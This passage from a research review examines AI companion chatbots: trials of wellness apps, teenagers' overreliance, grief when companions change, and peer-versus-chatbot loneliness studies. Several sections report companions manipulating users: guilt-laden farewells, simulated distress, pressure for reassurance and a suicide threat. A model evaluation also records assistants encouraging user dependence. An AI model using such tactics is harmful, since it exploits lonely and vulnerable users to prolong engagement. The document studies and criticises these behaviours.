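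In the Flourish app, students record how they feel and then talk to Sunnie, a chatbot with a long-term memory. Based on their mood and what they have done before, Sunnie recommends a short activity, such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The app gives badges for completed activities and summarises each week. Its makers want it to encourage contact with other people as well as with AI, so several activities involve someone else.

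In autumn 2024, Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to receive the Flourish app for six weeks or to wait. The waiting group could use whatever support their college offered. The researchers asked students with the app to use it at least two days a week, and 43% said they had done so throughout.

By the sixth week, students with Flourish reported more positive feelings than students in the waiting group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their resilience and sense of belonging also rose more. Their mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of whether life feels meaningful and engaging) held steady, while in the waiting group mindfulness fell and flourishing fell slightly. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change reliably.

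The social effects were small. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and the statistical model implies that it fell by about 0.15 points more among students with the app (0.05 points for each of the trial's three two-week intervals). By the same calculation, belonging rose by about 0.18 points more.

Cachia and colleagues tested eight main outcomes, and the six that favoured Flourish had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the six would pass a strict correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. The abstract also lists closeness to the community as a significant benefit, although its p-value was 0.07. The consistent direction of the effects makes it less likely that they are all due to chance, but no single effect is firmly established.

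Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. To help limit bias, the team registered its hypotheses in advance, published its data and had researchers without such ties collect the responses. But the students knew whether they had the app, so those who had it may have reported feeling better only because they had been given something meant to help. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

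Cachia and colleagues did not measure how students felt about Sunnie. They used the overlapping-circles scale, which other researchers use to measure closeness to a chatbot, to measure how close students felt to their university. They suspect that the social benefits came partly from the activities that involve other people. If they are right, Sunnie may have helped by pointing students to those activities, even if students felt no tie to it.

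Other studies of student chatbots have weaker designs. In *Generative AI-Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student*, 50 students with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety used a chatbot called Wayhaven for a week, and their symptoms fell. The published summary mentions no comparison group. People often enrol in such studies when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a week later anyway.

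### Treatment chatbots and the working alliance

Researchers are more likely to measure a bond when the product is a treatment, because psychotherapists have long believed that the working alliance helps patients recover. Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, is one example. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with major depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder used it, and their symptoms improved significantly. They also said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional, and communicate with it about as well.

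The studies of Noora and Flourish lack this sort of measurement, and it shows that people can report a good working relationship with software built for particular disorders. But everyone in that group used Therabot, so the comparison with a professional does not come from assigning some of them to a therapist. The ratings also don't establish that the relationship caused the improvement, because people whose symptoms are easing may well think better of whatever they are using.

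A more recent trial did include human therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week study of distressed university students. Those who used a conversational AI platform ended up less anxious than those who attended group therapy in person. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also used it more, and the alliance was indirectly linked to improvement through this greater use. We would expect this sequence if the designers' claim were true. However, the researchers did not assign students to stronger or weaker alliances, so the link is only a correlation.

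Good results from therapeutic chatbots don't automatically carry over to companions. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and kept the two kinds of product apart for this reason. They found the best evidence that therapeutic chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term, and much less evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness for long. Unlike a treatment, a companion usually has no agreed goal after which the user can stop.

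### Principles for teenagers' companions

Noora, Flourish and Therabot were built to meet needs their designers had identified, whereas Character.AI presented itself as interactive entertainment. Teenagers also used it to meet needs of their own. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from the site's Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had turned to characters for comfort or as substitutes for someone missing from their lives, such as a parent or partner. Some described lost sleep, worse school results and repeated failures to quit. One wrote of the characters, "I feel like I abandoned them," and still thought about them every day after deleting the app.

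From these posts and from earlier work on attachment and disengagement, Namvarpour and colleagues derived four design principles.

| Principle | What it asks of designers | What teenagers described |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive needs | Plan for emotional and social uses, even in a product sold as entertainment | Using characters as parents, partners and best friends |
| Attachment-awareness | Do not assume that users have supportive people around them, and do not answer a wish for closeness with a stock refusal | Turning to a character because of loneliness or a lack of parental support |
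| Respectful empathy | Be supportive and honest about being a machine, and point to things the user has actually achieved | Feeling guilt, grief or obligation towards a character |
| Ease of exit | Provide natural stopping points, let users save a conversation and leave, and encourage life offline | Wanting to stop, deleting the app and then reinstalling it |

The posts are good evidence that some teenagers have these experiences, but they don't show how common the experiences are. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so they were bound to find people who were worried about their use. Teenagers who chat casually have little reason to post about it. The study also had no comparison group or attachment scale, and its account of teenagers' bonds comes from what they chose to write.

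Nobody has yet tested the four principles by building a companion around them and comparing it with an ordinary one. The posts most clearly support ease of exit, because teenagers said they wanted to stop and asked each other how. In 18 posts, they wrote that they used the site less once they had made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities, which fits the advice to encourage life offline. These posts don't show that a prompt from the chatbot would have the same effect, because a teenager who reads a suggestion to make friends may not manage to.

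The advice on empathy is less well supported. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than warm words, and give the example of a chatbot that remembers a health complaint and asks about it later. But in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth affected people's feelings towards the chatbot much more than memory did. The participants were adults, and teenagers may respond differently.

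The principles can also conflict, because a companion that responds well to a lonely teenager's needs will probably be harder to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a later study by some of the same researchers, acknowledges this problem. It draws on 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers, and finds that reassurance can lead to a habit of seeking more. To manage the conflict, the study proposes a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model. The harness would control which memories the model receives and check each reply before the user sees it, for example to stop a character from becoming romantic against the user's wishes. Users could also inspect, correct, delete or export what the companion remembers.

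Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Namvarpour and colleagues cite reports of distress among teenagers who suddenly lost their characters, and argue that a forced ending can cause shock, while a voluntary one might bring relief. The best evidence would come from following teenagers who left gradually and others who were cut off, but their study could not make that comparison because it used posts from before the restrictions.

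### Tailored against generic

A trial that compares a tailored companion with a waiting list mixes two effects:

tailored − nothing = (generic − nothing) + (tailored − generic)

The first bracket is the benefit of having any reasonable chatbot, including the attention and hope it brings. The second is the benefit of tailoring. Suppose loneliness on a 100-point scale falls by 10 points with a tailored companion, 8 with a generic one and 2 on a waiting list. A trial without the generic companion would show a benefit of 8 points, and readers might credit all of it to the tailoring, which contributed only 2.

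Even a companion that isn't tailored to a group could well do much better than a waiting list. The companion in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues was not designed for any particular group, yet people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with it. Hwang and colleagues found that existing users of companions soon became attached to a plain chatbot with brief instructions. A tailored product could therefore easily beat a waiting list even if the tailoring added nothing. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) lists weak or missing comparison groups and short follow-up among the common faults of research on mental health chatbots in general.

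Group therapy is a tougher comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either, because its timing, its setting or the presence of other people could also explain a difference in the results. To find out whether tailoring works, researchers need to compare the tailored companion with a generic one that runs on the same language model, is equally warm, has the same memory and sends as many reminders. They should also tell both groups that their companion was made for people like them, because people who think they have the ordinary version may expect less from it.

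| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Generic companion against a waiting list | Whether having any companion helps |
| Tailored companion against a generic one | Whether the tailoring helps |
| Tailored companion against the same activities without a companion | Whether the conversation and the bond add anything |

The last comparison matters most for products such as Flourish. If students did equally well with a list of the same activities and a weekly reminder, there would be little reason to give them a chatbot that remembers their troubles. Participants in every group with a companion should also rate how close they feel to it. Otherwise a trial might show that tailoring improves well-being without showing whether it strengthens the bond.

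Jiang and colleagues' study of Deco came close to the second comparison, though its participants could probably tell which companion was the new one. The researchers who developed the companion harness suggest a similar comparison for teenagers, testing the same companion with their harness, with a general-purpose one and with none, and measuring support and self-disclosure as well as safety.

Cost helps to explain why such trials are rare. A common rule of thumb for the number of people a trial needs in each group is:

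people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

Flourish improved positive feelings by 0.33 standard deviations compared with a waiting list. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 150 people per group. If tailoring accounted for half of the effect, a trial against a generic chatbot would need about 590 per group. A company would have to pay for this much larger study, which might show that tailoring, its main selling point, is unnecessary.

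Comparing Noora with a general-purpose assistant matters more as general-purpose models improve. Noora's designers had to write hundreds of statements and sample answers to get reliable exercises out of GPT-4. A current assistant might run similar exercises after a paragraph of instructions, and many autistic people already have access to one. Noora could still be better, since its tested statements and closed format protect users in ways that an open-ended assistant doesn't, but a trial that compares Noora with a waiting list can't measure that advantage.

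## Attachment to companions, and companions that ask for care

A person can feel close to a companion, and miss it when it goes, without being attached to it in the psychological sense. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person relies on for safety and emotional stability. Four behaviours mark the relationship: seeking closeness, showing distress at separation, turning to the figure as a safe haven when something goes wrong, and using it as a secure base from which to explore.

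A toddler at a playground may show all four. She keeps her father in sight, cries if he walks off, runs to him when she falls, and climbs higher because he is sitting on the bench.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people who use AI companions also show all four markers. Much of the evidence comes from De Freitas's own research, including the loneliness experiments, and it is much stronger for some markers than for others.

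### Closeness, comfort and confidence

Some users seek closeness with their companions. In an interview study that De Freitas cites, 14 Replika users said they talked to their companion every day, and some kept the app open while they worked. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 people from Replika's Reddit forums to rate eight relationships. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close to it than to a close family member.

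These volunteers were probably unusual. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests many had few warm relationships to compare with Replika. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

As evidence that companions can be a safe haven, De Freitas cites the short-lived relief from loneliness that people feel after a chat. In another study, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. That is a serious benefit if they are right, though the study had no comparison group. The loneliness experiments are weaker evidence of a safe haven, because people choose to go to one when distressed, and those participants talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to.

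The evidence is weakest for companions acting as a secure base, as De Freitas acknowledges. It includes the Flourish trial, in which students with the app felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging, and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they used companions to practise social interaction. Neither result shows that a companion gave anyone the confidence to do something difficult, and the students' stronger sense of belonging may have come from the activities Flourish recommended.

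### Grief when a companion changes

Participants in the four-week trial said they were sad when their scheduled chats ended. Stronger evidence of separation distress comes from people who lost a companion they had chosen and often paid for.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users called the changed companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". In March 2023, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

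De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it. People were also posting four times as often, so the share of negative posts rose less steeply, from about 25% to 38%. It stayed high for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

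Some of this was grief and some was customer complaint. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, while those that mentioned a refund rose from 0.10% to 3.30%.

To separate mourning from disappointment, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 120 Replika users to imagine that things they valued had ceased to exist. Replika's chief executive helped to recruit them through the company's official channels. On a 100-point scale, users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character, but to be no more disappointed to lose it than to lose their favourite app (about 75 for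 each). So users evidently meant something more than disappointment by "mourning", at least when they imagined the loss.

These ratings don't fit well with another part of De Freitas's argument. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" and expects them to attract unusually strong attachment because they combine seven features: they reply, seem to empathise, are always available, appear to have a mind, validate the user, don't judge, and can appear to need care. Pets lack apparent empathy and validation, yet users expected to mourn a pet more than a companion, so a list of features is a poor guide to how strong an attachment will be.

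In an experiment, researchers randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 when the imagined companion stayed the same and 51 when it turned cold and rejecting. An offer from the company to restore the old companion lowered the second figure to 39 but raised the first to 16, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference.

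#### From Replika to GPT-5

*Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, a later version of this research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, added a second natural experiment. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that some users regarded as a friend. According to De Freitas's summary, both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that indicated poor mental health, and more often said their companion's personality was completely gone. On both platforms, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

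The difference between the platforms is consistent with companion apps attracting users who are more attached. The link between attachment and distress is harder to interpret, because the evidence for both comes from what people wrote online. Someone who writes emotionally may describe a deep bond and deep distress in the same message, however attached they were beforehand.

A study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o separates grief from protest more clearly. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Demands about users' rights were more common in posts with stronger complaints about being forced to switch, but language of grief and attachment was not, staying between 13% and 17%. The sample was small, but The Decoder's account suggests that giving users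 a choice might reduce the protest without changing the grief much. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then permanently retired it on 13 February 2026. The Guardian found many users in mourning as the date approached.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 changes that had disrupted people's relationships with an AI companion, and tracked the language of Reddit posts around the 19 that had enough data. It also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for the effects of other events. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately after a change, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Expressions of suicidal feeling, loneliness and depression rose more when the company had removed something the relationship depended on.

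Do and colleagues included most changes only if there was a record of users reacting badly, so their average doesn't apply to updates in general. A forum's language can also change because different people start posting. Their list is still a useful record of how companies handled these changes. In 20 of the 30 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

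### Whether the bond is true attachment

The review that Dolan describes, which covers 12 studies and appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, takes the opposing view. It accepts that these bonds matter to users but concludes that research has not shown them to be true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the four markers can prove. De Freitas gathers them largely from separate studies of different people. One group may feel close to a companion, another may mourn it and a third may feel less lonely after a chat, without any one person having a relationship with all these qualities. People may also grieve for a house or a long-running television series without having relied on it for safety.

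Real conversations contain few signs of separation distress. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 114 Character.AI and Replika conversation histories donated by 110 adults. They looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the histories. The most common were fairly mild, such as users treating the companion as though it had experiences of its own or telling it about their private lives. Distress about the attachment itself appeared in only two histories, and compulsive returning in one. Five histories contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours.

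Nguyen and colleagues coded harm separately and found harm linked to the relationship in 10.5% of the histories. Their results support the idea that intense reliance is concentrated in a few people. They are less informative about separation, because many of the histories were too short for the person to have had a chance to miss the companion. Among the histories with usable dates, the typical one covered only a few hours.

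Better evidence would come from testing the markers in the same users, with comparisons that rule out simpler explanations:

- **Separation distress:** when a service closes, some users could receive their old companion's memories and character on a new model, while others receive an equally good stranger. If both groups recovered equally fast, they had probably missed the service more than the particular companion. Existing users took quickly to a plain chatbot in the study by Hwang and colleagues, so this is a real possibility.
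- **Safe haven:** researchers could ask users about their mood several times a day and check the app's logs. Attached users should open the app more when they are upset than when they are merely bored, and should recover faster than they would with another pleasant distraction.
- **Secure base:** people could attempt something they had been avoiding, such as a difficult phone call, with either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot available beforehand. Attached users should be more willing to try with their own.

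To show addiction, researchers would need different evidence. They would have to follow people who try to cut down and find that they repeatedly fail and keep using the companion even though it harms them. The reports of teenagers who deleted and reinstalled Character.AI suggest that this happens to some users. But De Freitas also cites a 21-day trial in which people found word games more habit-forming than a companion, so frequent use alone is weak evidence of addiction.

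### How a show of need holds a user

Attachment concerns the comfort a person seeks. Psychologists also describe a complementary caregiving system, which motivates people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A baby's cry activates this system in a parent. De Freitas argues that an AI companion can activate it too, by presenting itself as lonely, anxious or afraid that the user will leave.

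The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s, beeped when it was hungry and died if its owner neglected it. Children looked after it although it could do very little for them in return. A companion built on a language model can express a much wider range of needs and fit them to the user's life. Scientific American reports that some companions claim to have anxiety or depression.

A show of need can keep a user in a conversation as follows. The user says they have to go. The companion replies that it will be lonely. The user feels responsible and writes something reassuring, which gives the companion another message to answer. For an attached user, leaving now has two costs:

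cost of leaving = comfort given up + guilt about abandoning the companion

Makers of companion apps usually earn more when people use them more, so they have an incentive to encourage attachment and to build companions that ask for care, even when this harms users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses four potentially harmful traits in detail, including a tendency to make users protective and an anxious attachment style in the companion. It presents the links between these traits and their effects as hypotheses.

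People can feel this guilt even when they know they are talking to software. In *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2024), a study of Reddit posts about Replika, Laestadius and colleagues found that users who had become emotionally dependent often felt that Replika had needs and emotions they must attend to. This sense of obligation distinguishes their dependence from dependence on a game or a social media feed, which doesn't appear to suffer when its user stops.

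#### What companions write when users say goodbye

De Freitas and two colleagues tested for such appeals in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They chatted with companion apps, said goodbye after four messages and classified the replies.

The researchers audited six apps, though some accounts say five. Five of the six, including Replika and Chai, used manipulative tactics, and 37.4% of the farewell replies across those five were manipulative. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, used none.

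Most of these replies either suggested that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. One read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Others hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, and a few described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's wrist. These replies came after four messages, so they can't have been a response to a long relationship.

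The researchers take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. That is plausible, but one wellness app is a small sample. De Freitas also has ties to Flourish's maker, so an independent audit would be more persuasive.

In experiments with members of the general public, the tactics made people stay longer and write more after saying goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which is the largest effect, not the average. People normally do very little in an app after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may amount to a few extra messages. The experiments don't show whether repeated appeals would keep people on an app for months or eventually drive them away.

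#### Users whose companions pressed them to stay

Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 shared extracts from their chats. Several described companions that pressed them for reassurance.

One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. A woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it and said it didn't believe that she did. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

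The worst case involved a companion that another user had created, based on a character from a novel. It insulted the woman using it, objected to her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to break up. She left anyway, but the threat made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Quarrels could also be profitable. One participant's companion would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

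The study concludes that developers design companions to keep users, but chat extracts can't show what developers intended. A language model may produce jealous messages because it learned from fiction about jealous lovers, and another user wrote the description of the character that threatened suicide. Users would face the same pressure whether or not developers intended it, but developers would need a different remedy in each case. The sample was small, and some participants had already posted publicly about their experiences. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so some users do leave.

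### A stronger bond or a harder exit

Users who talk for longer after a company adds emotional pleas to its companion have not necessarily become more attached. People also stay longer when they feel guilty or trapped, and usage logs record both in the same way. The farewell experiments are good evidence that such tactics can prolong conversations without attachment, since they worked on members of the general public who had no established relationship with the companion.

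Researchers need to ask different questions to distinguish a bond from difficulty leaving. A person with a strong bond should look forward to the next conversation and be glad they had the previous one. Someone who stays out of guilt may dread the goodbye, feel relief when the app is unavailable, and wish they had left sooner. Both are probably true of some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

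A companion can ask for care without manipulating its user. In the experiment with Vincent, people who advised the chatbot about its mistakes became kinder to themselves. Vincent's requests gave them something useful to do during the conversation and did not penalise them for ending it. A plea that appears only when the user tries to leave gives them nothing useful to do. The timing of a request may therefore matter more than whether the companion asks at all, though nobody has compared the two directly.

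#### Two untested predictions

De Freitas derives two predictions from the idea that companions capture the caregiving system:

- **Attachment makes pleas more effective.** If researchers make users more attached to a companion, a show of distress at the goodbye should extend the conversation by more than it does for less attached users.
- **Responsibility for the companion displaces human company.** Users who feel responsible for the companion, or guilty about leaving it, should see less of other people, even when researchers allow for how much comfort they seek from it.

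An experiment could test the prediction about pleas by varying the strength of users' bonds for a few weeks and then randomly assigning a neutral or a distressed farewell. De Freitas suggests strengthening the bond through personalisation, repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure. In the four-week trial, memory barely changed how people felt about the chatbot, so personalisation would probably be a poor choice. Varying the chatbot's warmth would be more likely to produce two groups that differ in attachment.

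The prediction about human company is harder to test. Researchers can choose who gets a needy companion but not who feels responsible for it, and people who already have few friends may be quicker to take on a companion's troubles. A trial could at least compare needy and self-sufficient versions of an equally warm companion and record how often users see other people over several months. If users of the needy version saw other people less often, that would support De Freitas's explanation over the more common one, that companions satisfy people's wish for company or let them avoid difficult relationships.

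#### Keeping the support and removing the distress

De Freitas doesn't want to prevent attachment, which can be beneficial, and proposes keeping the features that make a companion reliable, such as constant availability, validation and empathic replies, while removing those that make it unreliable or hard to leave. Developers would avoid abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises, and would remove appeals to guilt, simulated distress when the user says goodbye, and descriptions of physical restraint.

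There is a strong case for companions not expressing distress when users say goodbye. Such expressions lengthen conversations, there is no evidence that they help users, and Flourish's replies show that an app can do without them. Chen and Hiniker likewise recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, which is similar to the "ease of exit" that other researchers propose for teenagers.

The features that De Freitas would keep are more contentious. Chen and Hiniker say that a companion's promise always to be there fosters co-dependency, and they describe constant validation as one way companions manufacture intimacy. One of their participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It praised her for protecting herself, and she began to seek its judgement more often. A person needs some reassurance from a safe haven, but a secure base should also help them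 face what they are avoiding, and praise for giving up encourages them to keep avoiding it.

### How models respond to increasingly dependent users

In the cases so far, the companion expresses the need, but often the user is the one who does. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how far eight general-purpose models, all free to consumers in April 2026, went along with the user's need.

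Another language model played the user in 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges, taking the part of one of four people, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed man of 58. Each conversation began with an ordinary request. In some, the user then increasingly treated the model they were talking to as a person. In others, they became more attached to it or more dependent on it. Some conversations combined all three changes, and a control condition had none.

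Two language models rated every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the user's attachment or dependence). An ordinary empathic reply to a distressed user was meant to score 1, so a model could reply with empathy and still do well.

| Model | Company | Average score from the main judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.26 |
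| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.82 |
| Grok (older fast version) | xAI | 0.99 |

These averages include the control conversations. When the user escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one dependent user, "Yes, come to me first", adding that this would save time compared with "chasing opinions". In a separate trial run of 36 exchanges, the older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved".

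No human rated the conversations, and the main judge was a Claude model that had also played the user, so its preference for Claude needs checking. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order but gave them much closer scores. Its highest average was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with seven times for the Claude judge. The judges' verdicts also differed in 10 of the 24 main comparisons between a type of pressure and the control condition. The ranking is therefore fairly dependable, but the size of the gaps is not.

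Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size. Singh and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than size, which is encouraging because companies can change how they train models. All eight models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which researchers tested for sycophancy later in 2026, so the ranking of companies may have changed.

CoMPASS measures how a model responds when the user pushes for a closer relationship. It doesn't test whether a model will start asking for care, and it doesn't cover dedicated companion apps, where a developer or another user may have designed the character to be needy. A model that scores well as a plain assistant could still plead with a user at bedtime if it is instructed to play a lover who is afraid of being alone.

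## Trials of what companions do for well-being

Whether a companion helps its users depends partly on what they would otherwise have done with the time. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chat briefly relieved loneliness. But in one of their experiments, people who did nothing for 15 minutes became lonelier, so almost any activity would have seemed helpful by comparison. Longer trials have compared chatbots with a fellow student, a one-line diary, word games, other versions of the same chatbot and everyday life.

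### A chatbot, a fellow student and a diary

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested a chatbot against a demanding comparison, another person. The study began as a University of British Columbia thesis, and a journal version followed in 2026. It recruited 296 first-semester students, since many students at that stage have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones.

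For two weeks, some students exchanged daily texts with another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that Li designed to give consistent support based on principles from relationship science. The rest wrote one sentence a day about what they had done. Li told Crisis Now that both texting groups used chat rooms that the researchers assigned, so the human and the chatbot communicated in much the same way.

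Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept the diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam did ease negative mood. Feeling better after a chat evidently differs from feeling less lonely in general, as the short experiments had already suggested.

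The tie between Sam and the diary is less certain than it sounds. Turned around, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives the smallest difference that a trial is likely to detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 4 ÷ √(people per group)

With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller advantage of Sam over the diary. The human group also provided less independent information than its size suggests, because two students who text each other tend to have a good or bad fortnight together.

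Another problem is that the human pairs first met briefly face to face, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Some of their advantage may have come from that meeting, or from knowing that they might run into each other on campus. The meeting spoils the comparison as a test of whether a person's texts relieve loneliness better than a chatbot's. It matters much less to a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme for pairing new students, because meeting people is part of such a scheme.

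A better memory would probably not have closed the gap between Sam and the student. A chatbot that forgot each conversation could not ask how yesterday's exam had gone, as a student could, but memory barely changed how people felt about the chatbot in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Most of the students were not severely lonely. They may have been well placed to benefit from a new acquaintance, whereas someone who has become wary of other people might struggle to keep up a daily exchange with a stranger. The trial is good evidence about new students but weaker evidence about the people to whom companion apps are often recommended.

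### How the comparison changes the answer

A trial measures the effect of a companion by subtraction:

effect of the companion = change with the companion − change in the comparison group

Suppose that new students start the term with an average loneliness of 50 out of 100, and that those with a companion score 49 two weeks later. These invented figures show what three trials would report about that same companion:

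| Comparison group | Its loneliness after two weeks | Apparent effect of the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 53 | 4 points less lonely |
| Keeps a short diary | 49 | None |
| Texts a fellow student | 45 | 4 points lonelier |

In all three trials, the loneliness scores of people who used the companion went from 50 to 49. The trials could still produce headlines that the companion relieves loneliness, does nothing for it or makes people lonelier, depending on how the comparison group fared. In the last row, users ended up lonelier than they would have been with a human correspondent, though no lonelier than they had been at the start.

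The first row is most relevant to a student who is awake at two in the morning with nobody to text. The trial of the Flourish app made that sort of comparison, since its other group only waited. The diary comparison checks whether the conversation itself adds anything. People who do something small every day for a study may feel better because they have a routine or expect to feel better, and both the companion and diary groups get that benefit.

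### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University used word games for the same purpose. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle, Connections and a mini crossword on the *New York Times* site. Both tasks involved typing alone on a device, and both products rewarded regular use, so the main difference was that only Replika offered company.

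The 155 people who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, which they had to prove with screenshots, and the groups hardly differed in this. At the end, the Replika users and the players did not differ reliably in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with friendships and sense of belonging), or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

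The groups did differ on one measure, the desire to connect. After a week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale, equivalent to wanting company only "a little", and players scored 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be welcome. However, the three questions were only about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so some participants may have been thinking of Replika.

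#### What the mediation analysis adds

Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides a pattern. They found that wanting company was linked to anthropomorphising Replika (seeing human qualities in it), and that people who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater effect on their relationships.

To connect these findings, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. They multiplied the estimates for the two steps:

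- Wanting company to anthropomorphism: 0.54
- Anthropomorphism to reported effect on relationships: 0.30
- Link that runs through anthropomorphism: 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

The remaining link was 0.13, which makes a total of 0.29. A little over half of the association therefore ran through anthropomorphism.

The calculation cannot show that seeing a mind in Replika caused anything, because the researchers did not assign people to see one. The word-game results add to this doubt. Players who attributed more mental qualities to the games also reported a greater effect on their relationships, and the estimate for this second step was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Word games are unlikely to have affected players' relationships by seeming conscious. It seems more likely that some people give higher answers to both kinds of question.

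Guingrich and Graziano call the pattern a possible cause for concern, but the reported effects were mostly good. By the last day, people who saw Replika as more human were considerably more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they showed no corresponding change on the social health scale. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale did not detect, or they may have answered favourably because they liked Replika.

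#### Which habit lasted

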